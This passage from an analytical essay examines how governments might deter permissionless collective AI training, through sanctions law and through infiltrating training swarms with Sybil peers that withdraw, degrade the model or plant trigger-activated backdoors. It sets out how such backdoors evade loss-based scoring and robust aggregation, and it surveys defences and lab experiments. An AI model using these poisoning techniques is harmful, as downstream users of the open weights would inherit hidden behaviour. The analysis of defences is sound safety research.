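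A worker who keeps tokens in a private wallet can still move them after a sanctions listing, because no bank handles the transfer. Selling them is harder, because exchanges can trace tokens from a listed address through several later wallets. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze their own tokens. Circle, which issues USDC, froze about \$75,000 at the Tornado Cash addresses on the day they were listed.

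Sanctions probably couldn't cover published weights. IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether a model's weights qualify.

### No program covers training a model

OFAC can list someone only after finding that they did something an executive order describes. The existing orders cover terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, drug trafficking, malicious cyber activity and the conduct of particular governments, among other things. None makes training a language model with strangers a ground for listing.

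OFAC could look for sanctionable conduct somewhere in the network. Suppose North Korean hackers rent chips with stolen money, join an open training run and earn tokens. OFAC could immediately add their wallets to its sanctions list. To list the foundation or the subnet's owner, it would normally need to find that the foundation or owner gave the hackers material support. An automatic payment to a stranger is weak evidence of such support, at least until someone warns the operators and they do nothing.

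If OFAC sanctioned even one peer, American peers in the same run would be exchanging updates with a sanctioned person. Liability is strict, so not knowing this would not fully protect them. A whitelisted run could remove the sanctioned peer and show OFAC its records, but a permissionless run has no list of names to check, so cautious American contributors might leave.

Alternatively, the president could declare a new emergency about the foreign development of advanced AI. An August 2023 executive order on American investment in Chinese technology, also based on IEEPA, is a partial precedent. Under the resulting rule, Americans had to report certain investments in Chinese companies that develop models with more than $10^{23}$ operations, and could not invest above $10^{25}$. Covenant-72B used nearly five times the lower figure. The rule does not freeze anyone's property, but it shows that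 the government can write a computing threshold into an emergency program.

A president can also ban dealings in a token by name. In March 2018, President Trump forbade Americans to deal in the petro, a cryptocurrency issued by Venezuela's government, which was hostile to the United States. A similar order against TAO would be harder to justify, because the president would have to describe a foreign threat from models that Americans help train and that are weaker than ones anyone can download from large companies. Courts rarely question a declaration of emergency, so the main obstacles would be political.

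### How European law differs

In the EU, which has no Howey test, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers tokens that are not already financial instruments. It generally requires anyone who offers such a token to the public to publish a detailed description called a white paper. MiCA exempts tokens that people receive automatically for maintaining a ledger or validating transactions, but Bittensor's miners do neither, so a subnet could not safely rely on that exemption. A seller can comply by publishing the white paper, and training would continue as before.

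EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments, which makes a sudden listing less likely. They are also more lenient toward honest mistakes, because the regulations usually excuse anyone who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking them. But the EU is willing to ban a token outright, as it did in October 2025 when it prohibited transactions in A7A5, a ruble-backed stablecoin that it said helped Russia avoid sanctions.

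### What each threat asks people to do

A sanctions listing would frighten American contributors much more than the fines in the earlier examples. The peer renting eight B200s, with its profit of \$4,608 a month, needed a 9.2 percent monthly chance of a penalty to leave. With the maximum civil penalty, the figure is

$$p = \frac{4{,}608}{377{,}700} \approx 1.2\%$$

OFAC usually settles for far less than the maximum penalty, and it mostly pursues companies. But the peer would also risk losing its exchange account, which the exchange could close without waiting for OFAC to prove a violation.

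Sanctions therefore come closer than securities law to deterring contributors with the threat of punishment, if those contributors are American or need exchanges that serve Americans. The threat is weaker for peers who can spend their tokens elsewhere, and it barely affects volunteers, who have nothing to cash out. Deposits to Tornado Cash fell sharply after it was sanctioned but never stopped, and hackers, who had the least to lose from breaking another law, kept using it.

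The threat of sanctions also gives leverage only if somebody can meet the conditions for avoiding or lifting them. A company can leave OFAC's list by showing that it has cut its ties with a hostile government or stopped the conduct that led to the listing. If the objection were to strangers training a model together, OFAC would have to tell the company what to change, and no existing order specifies what that would be. A foundation could offer to screen its peers, which would satisfy a government worried about North Korean hackers but would also turn a permissionless network into one that admits only approved peers.

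## Infiltrating and poisoning a training swarm

Anyone with the right hardware, including an intelligence service, can join a permissionless run. If a government could not identify or frighten the members of a training swarm, as developers sometimes call the machines in a run, it could add its own machines under false names. Those machines could later leave all at once, submit bad updates, or plant hidden behavior in the model. The government would not need a law against training or the help of a foreign court.

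### What a false identity costs

In a Sybil attack, one party joins a network under many identities. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, explains why such attacks are hard to prevent. Peer-to-peer networks often protect themselves by giving the same task to several members and comparing the results, which is useless if one party secretly controls all of those members.

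Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for newcomers, a network can tell two members apart only by setting a task that one party could not do alone. Someone with 50 times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can therefore pass as 50 members. The network also has to test everybody at once, or an attacker can reuse one machine for each identity in turn. He concluded that a large network without such an authority can't realistically rule out Sybil attacks and can only increase the resources each identity requires.

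Bittensor charges a registration fee in TAO, which discourages people from opening thousands of idle accounts but would not deter a government. An infiltrator that behaves gets its stake, or deposit, back, so staking costs it little. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Every peer in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight B200 chips, and all the peers trained during the same 20 minutes, which is close to the simultaneous test that Douceur described. The hardest requirement is useful work, because each identity must keep improving the model to keep its place.

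Pluralis-8B required much less, essentially a Hugging Face account and a gaming card. Making a run affordable to more people also makes it cheaper to infiltrate. At an assumed 50 cents an hour per card, filling half of Pluralis-8B's 60 or so contributor places for the full 40 days would have cost about \$14,000.

### How Gauntlet judges a stranger's work

In the Covenant-72B run, a scoring validator used Covenant AI's Gauntlet software to measure how much an update reduced the model's error. Lidin and colleagues define the score as

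$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on a random sample of training text, $\theta$ is the shared model, $\Delta$ is the peer's update and $\beta$ is a small step size. If the error is 2.400 before the validator applies the update and 2.397 afterward, the score is 0.003. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

These scores vary from round to round even when a peer changes nothing, so the validator ranks the tested peers against one another and keeps a long-run rating for each, much as chess federations do for players. In the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run, it compared five peers per round.

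A dishonest peer could copy another peer's update or submit the same work under two names. To catch this, the validator assigns each peer its own portion of text, then measures how much the peer's update improves the model on that portion and on random text. If the peer trained on its portion, the improvement is usually larger there than on random text. A copied update shows no such advantage on average. The validator multiplies each peer's rating by a running average of this comparison, so a copier's score falls toward zero.

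Pay rises with the square of the score. If scores were proportional to chips, one peer with ten chips would earn ten times as much as ten peers with one chip each, so people who want tokens have a reason to pool their chips under one identity. An infiltrator who wants influence has a reason to split chips across many identities, because every selected update counts equally in the average, however many chips produced it.

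An update could still dominate the average by being very large. If five updates had sizes of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 300, the last would make up about 96 percent of the total in a plain average. Lidin and colleagues explain that the Covenant-72B run scaled updates relative to their median size, which is 3 in this example, so that no single peer could dominate.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two remaining risks. A peer may misbehave in a way that the scoring doesn't detect, or it may get one harmful update into the average before its score falls.

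### Buying half of the places

Covenant-72B used at most 20 updates a round, so an infiltrator with ten peers could have supplied half of each combined update. Ten peers need at least 80 B200s, which at \$7.99 per chip-hour would cost about \$15,300 a day, or \$1.2 million for the whole run. The infiltrator's peers would also have had to outrank some of the roughly 17 honest contributors competing for the same 20 places.

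Until it turned hostile, the infiltrator would have paid for half of the training. It would also have sped up the run, because honest peers filled only 16.9 of the 20 places on average. With all 20 filled, the run would have gone about 18 percent faster and been roughly a week ahead by day 40.

The network might even cover the cost of infiltrating it. In the earlier example of a subnet with 20 peers and TAO at \$250, each peer made \$23 an hour after paying rent. Ten infiltrating peers would together make \$230 an hour, funded by the people who buy TAO.

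### Leaving, spoiling and hiding

The mildest thing an infiltrator can do is leave. If its ten peers quit on day 40 and the seven honest peers they had displaced were gone too, ten contributors would remain instead of the usual 17. If newcomers took two weeks to fill the gap, the run would lose about three days' work, less than the week it had gained from the infiltrator's machines. A simultaneous departure could also destabilize training and force a return to a checkpoint, as it did in INTELLECT-1, but that would lose only hours or days more.

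Degradation means making the model worse at everything, and crude attempts are easy to notice. Suppose ten of 24 active peers start sending harmful updates and the validator tests five peers at random. It has a 95 percent chance of testing at least one of the ten in the first round. The staff would also see the model's error jump. They could discard the last few rounds, losing 21 minutes of training for each, and exclude the worst-scoring peers. An infiltrator that had spent \$600,000 to reach day 40 would have caused a few hours of damage and then the same gap in membership that it could have caused by leaving.

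A hidden behavior, or backdoor, is much harder to notice. The model works normally until a user's message contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger, and then does something its developers never intended. Gauntlet tests updates on ordinary text, which would almost never contain the trigger, so a good score is no evidence that an update is free of a backdoor. No one seems to have published a test of a backdoor against Gauntlet, or in any collective run as large as Covenant-72B.

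A government may not need to join a training run to try to poison it. Most developers train on public web text, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly grew with model size. Such documents could end up in a company's training data as easily as in a collective's, so this method wouldn't single out collectives.

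Later training often fails to remove a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which planted behavior survived instruction-following and preference training. According to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), safety training deactivates backdoors planted during fine-tuning but doesn't eliminate them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) adds that adversarial training, in which developers try to provoke bad behavior and correct it, sometimes hid the backdoor by teaching models to recognize their triggers better.

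### Averages that resist bad updates

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a calculation that a few bad updates can't distort much. Suppose five peers propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −50 to the same weight. The average is about −9, but the median, the middle value, is 1.0. A trimmed mean gives a similar result by dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum, a method from 2017, selects the update closest to its nearest neighbors, assuming that honest updates resemble one another. Clipping shrinks any update above a certain size, but it doesn't affect a normal-sized update that points in the wrong direction.

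All of these methods rely on an honest majority. With 20 updates, the median offers no protection once ten are hostile and agree. Krum's guarantee requires more than $2f+2$ updates when $f$ are hostile, so with 20 updates it covers at most eight hostile ones. Experiments often assume a smaller hostile share. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), for example, tests the median and the trimmed mean with 10 and 20 percent of machines corrupted, on a statistical model far simpler than a language model.

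Compression also makes it hard to use the median in a run like Covenant-72B. Each peer sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, so most peers would have sent no value for any given weight. If the validator treated the missing values as zeros, the median would usually be zero and the model would barely learn.

Stronger methods repeatedly remove the most unusual updates. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) describes these methods' guarantee as a limit on how far the result can be from the average of the honest updates. The limit grows with the natural spread of the honest updates and with the square root of the share of peers that are hostile, so going from 5 to 20 percent hostile peers doubles the limit. Most of these methods have to measure that spread across every parameter at once, which takes too much computation for a language model. RandEigen, which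 measures the spread on random lower-dimensional samples, is the best practical method that Huang and colleagues found.

Huang and colleagues then showed that a faint signal can get past RandEigen. They wanted data owners to be able to mark their text with a watermark, a statistical pattern, and later prove that someone had trained a model on it. The party running the training used RandEigen to try to filter the watermark out. No existing watermark remained reliably detectable, but one they designed to resemble ordinary updates did. When 3.3 percent of the data carried this watermark, a trace at least as strong as the one they found would have appeared by chance about once in 55 tests. At 13.3 percent, the odds were about one in 20 billion.

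The watermark survived because it was consistent. Random differences between updates largely cancel out over many rounds, while a small push in the same direction adds up. The result shows that removing outliers can't guarantee a clean model. It does not prove that a harmful backdoor could pass the same filter, because a watermark is only a slight bias in word choice.

### Checking the work itself

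A network could also check whether a machine did the computation it was assigned. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes a way to do this for text generation. As a machine generates text, it records a small fingerprint of the largest numbers inside the model, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. This is much faster than generating the text because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. In the tests, the method detected every use of a different model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

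A full cryptographic proof would be far too slow. Ong and colleagues cite one system that would need about 23 days to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had generated a 2,000-token answer, and another 18 days to check the proof.

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in its INTELLECT-2 run, where strangers' machines generated answers for reinforcement learning. According to *INTELLECT-2*, the company could audit a random sample, because operators who don't know which batches it will check have a reason to be honest about all of them. If cheating on a batch saves \$1 and the company audits one batch in 20, a penalty above \$20 makes cheating unprofitable. This deters people who cheat to save money, but an infiltrator who wants to harm the model may not care about the penalty.

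Verde, a system from Gensyn, covers training as well. Several machines do the same job, and if their results differ, a referee compares their intermediate records to find the first step where they disagree, then recomputes only that step. Each comparison halves the search, so 20 are enough for a job of a million steps. Machines that run the job correctly must produce exactly the same numbers, so Gensyn wrote software that always runs the calculations in the same order.

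Verde needs at least two machines for each job, which halves the useful work a group can do. It also requires everyone to follow the same recipe exactly. Gauntlet lets peers improve on the recipe, for instance by training on more data, which Lidin and colleagues consider an advantage. Neither TOPLOC nor Verde detects harmful training text, since a machine can process poisoned text correctly.

### What attackers achieved in experiments

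Researchers have attacked three kinds of collective training in the laboratory. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) studied pre-training in which machines hold different stages of a model. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning with the same arrangement. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied reinforcement learning in which machines share their answers. The models had between 0.4 and 4 billion parameters.

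| Experiment | Hostile share | Damage without a defense | With a defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | 25% of each stage | Error rises from 3.82 to as much as 11.76 | 3.81 to 3.84 for attacks on forward results; up to 3.99 for attacks on error signals |
| Fine-tuning (Ersoy and colleagues) | One of four stages | With the trigger, the model answers 94% of unsafe requests, up from 20% | Over 60% after safety training |
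| Reinforcement learning (Blagoev and colleagues) | 25% of answers | Unwanted phrase in nearly all answers; false sum in about 90% | Filters stop the phrase, but not needlessly long answers |

A model guessing at random among the 128,256 tokens that Llama 3 models use would have an error of 11.76, so the worst attack in the pre-training experiment prevented any learning. Dolatabadi and colleagues defended against it by placing trusted verifier machines between the stages. Each verifier compares what a worker sends with a running average of recent results and bans workers that deviate too often.

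This defense caught most of the destructive attacks but completely missed four milder ones, which altered the error signals passed backward through the model. Those four raised the final error by 2 to 4.5 percent. By the scaling formula used earlier, Covenant-72B's error halfway through training would have been 2 percent above its final value, so damage of this size would matter if it carried over to a large model. Nobody has shown that it would, and the experiments used only small models and short runs. The gap could shrink with more training.

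The verifiers need every worker to be honest at the start and most workers in each stage to stay honest. The training run by Pluralis, which employs the researchers, fits these conditions because Pluralis trained alone for the first 5,000 steps and kept some of its own machines in every stage. In the main tests, only a quarter of the hostile workers acted at once. The defense still worked when up to 60 percent did, but beyond that it flagged more honest workers. A state that owned all the hostile machines could make them all act at once.

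The fine-tuning experiment is more worrying because the attack barely affected the model's ordinary performance. Ersoy and colleagues controlled only one middle stage of a 1-billion-parameter model and never saw the users' text or the model's answers. Safety training, the only defense they tested, erased a cruder version of the backdoor but not the main one. But no other participant held the attacker's stage. In Pluralis-8B, about 16 machines held each middle stage and averaged their weights, which would have diluted a change made by only one. Long and colleagues' plan for a model that nobody can extract would make a hidden change harder to find afterward, since outsiders could not inspect the weights. They suggest that different participants monitor the model's behavior together and publish their measurements.

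Reinforcement learning is vulnerable because the reward usually depends on the final answer. If a solution reaches the right result but includes an irrelevant sentence, the model learns the sentence along with the mathematics. Blagoev and colleagues tried two filters. The first rejected text that the shared model was unlikely to have written. It stopped the planted phrase and malicious code but not a false sum. The second used another language model as a judge. It stopped the phrase and the code, and the models eventually unlearned the false sum, but it also rejected about a quarter of good solutions. Neither filter could stop correct but needlessly long answers, though a length limit would help.

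In some of these tests, the attack failed when the hostile share was very small. It still worked at low shares when each machine chose its own questions, because the attacker then wrote every answer to the questions it picked. INTELLECT-2 limited the danger differently, by letting only trusted machines update the model, which again moves control to a company.

### Decoy files, hostile relays and other precedents

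The music industry ran the largest known campaign of this kind. In the early 2000s, record companies hired firms such as Overpeer and MediaDefender to fill file-sharing networks with decoy files, which were named after songs but contained noise, silence or a short loop. In 2003, Madonna's label released decoys in which she swore at the downloader. Researchers who crawled Kazaa found that more than half of the copies of some popular new songs were corrupted.

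Decoy songs wasted people's time and may have sent some of them to legal stores, but they did not stop file sharing. A disappointed user could delete the file and try another, and sites soon offered ratings, comments and lists of trusted uploaders. A poisoned model is harder to replace than a song, because users can't check it just by listening and there may be no clean copy. However, the decoys were widely known, so they could also discourage people who had not yet downloaded one.

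The decoys also led to an outage at a lawful business. In May 2008, MediaDefender's computers flooded the servers of Revision3, an internet television company that used BitTorrent to distribute its own shows, and knocked it offline for a holiday weekend. MediaDefender had been secretly listing its decoys on Revision3's server, and the flood began when Revision3 cut off that access.

At least one state-funded operation has also targeted a volunteer network. In 2014, someone added about 115 relays to Tor, a network of volunteers' computers that hides its users' internet addresses. The relays made up about 6 percent of the capacity at Tor's entry points and stayed for five months before the Tor Project found and removed them. A federal judge later confirmed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had identified a defendant's address while doing research on Tor for the Defense Department,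 and that the FBI had subpoenaed it. The operation aimed to identify people rather than break the network. Infiltrators of a training collective may also be more likely to try to identify participants than to disrupt training, since a peer inside the run can collect addresses without harming anything.

No government appears to have been publicly caught infiltrating or poisoning a collective's training run. This is weak evidence that none has tried, because a successful operation could look like a software fault or an unreliable peer. The closest known case involving a state is Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. Researchers suspect that it publishes articles in bulk partly so that AI models will absorb its claims, although they disagree about how much effect it has had. The best-documented sabotage of AI training was by an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance, which dismissed the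 intern in 2024 for interfering with its training work and then sued for 8 million yuan.

### Why a secret operation deters nobody

Secret sabotage can ruin a run without deterring the next one, because organizers who don't suspect it will simply try again.

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had this limitation. It destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iranian engineers seem to have initially mistaken the failures for ordinary faults. Iran replaced the machines and later expanded its program. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran.

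A backdoor denies users nothing until somebody reveals it, because the model still works. The organizers would then want to return to a checkpoint from before the infiltrator joined. If the infiltrator joined on day 10 of an 81-day run and they found out on day 50, they would lose 40 days of training, far more than they would lose if any server were seized. They could see from the blockchain's records which keys had contributed and when, but not which other keys belonged to the infiltrator.

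A government could try to get this effect with an announcement alone, since organizers could not easily prove that their model was clean. But they might ignore an unsupported claim from a hostile government. To convince them, the government would have to demonstrate the trigger, which would give the organizers something to train against and a reason to look for the peers responsible. The organizers would then tighten admission, and the government would have to start again with new identities, new hardware and weeks of useful work.

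Open weights make the ethical problem worse. Anyone could download a poisoned model, adapt it and build it into a product without knowing where it came from. If criminals discovered the trigger, they could use it against a clinic or a school that had never heard of the training run. The government could not recall the copies, and it would have made a model more dangerous while claiming to protect the public from dangerous AI. American computer-crime law exempts lawfully authorized intelligence and police work, but the laws in other users' countries may not.

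Withdrawal is the easiest of the three to justify, since every peer is free to leave, and it does the least damage. A government that wants to harm a run without harming its users would probably do better to leave the run alone and buy the chips it would otherwise have rented.

### Distrust and the move to approved members

The best case for infiltration as a deterrent rests on general distrust rather than any particular operation. If people believed that governments routinely join open runs, they would doubt every model those runs produced. Organizers start a project when $q \cdot V > C$, and distrust could lower both the chance of success, $q$, and the value of the finished model, $V$. In the earlier example of a \$2 million run for a model worth \$10 million, organizers needed a 20 percent chance of success. If hospitals and banks refused to use the model and its value fell by half, they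 would need 40 percent.

Contributors might hesitate too, since few people want to donate electricity to a model that a spy agency may be corrupting. Once the suspicion existed, this deterrence would require almost nothing from the government. It would also affect every open project, including harmless university runs. Organizers would have no way to comply, because the complaint is only that strangers can join, and there is no other conduct they could promise to stop.

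Projects can, however, stop admitting strangers. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche's first large run accepted only approved contributors, and a project worried about infiltrators could quickly do the same. This solves Douceur's problem by creating the authority he considered necessary. But whoever approves the contributors then knows who they are, and a court can order that person to hand over the list or remove someone from it. A government might consider this a success, because a whitelisted run gives it someone to threaten. The exception would be a group of friends in countries that refuse to cooperate, since neither infiltrators nor the courts could reach them.

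Many experienced file sharers similarly moved to invitation-only sites, partly to avoid decoys and partly to avoid lawsuits. One of the largest was OiNK, a music site with about 180,000 members. In October 2007, British and Dutch police seized its servers and arrested its founder, which they could do because the site had one operator and a known address. Two replacements opened within weeks, and in 2010 an English jury acquitted the founder of conspiracy to defraud. A closed training run would take longer to replace, because it needs an experienced team and expensive chips as well as a list of trusted members.
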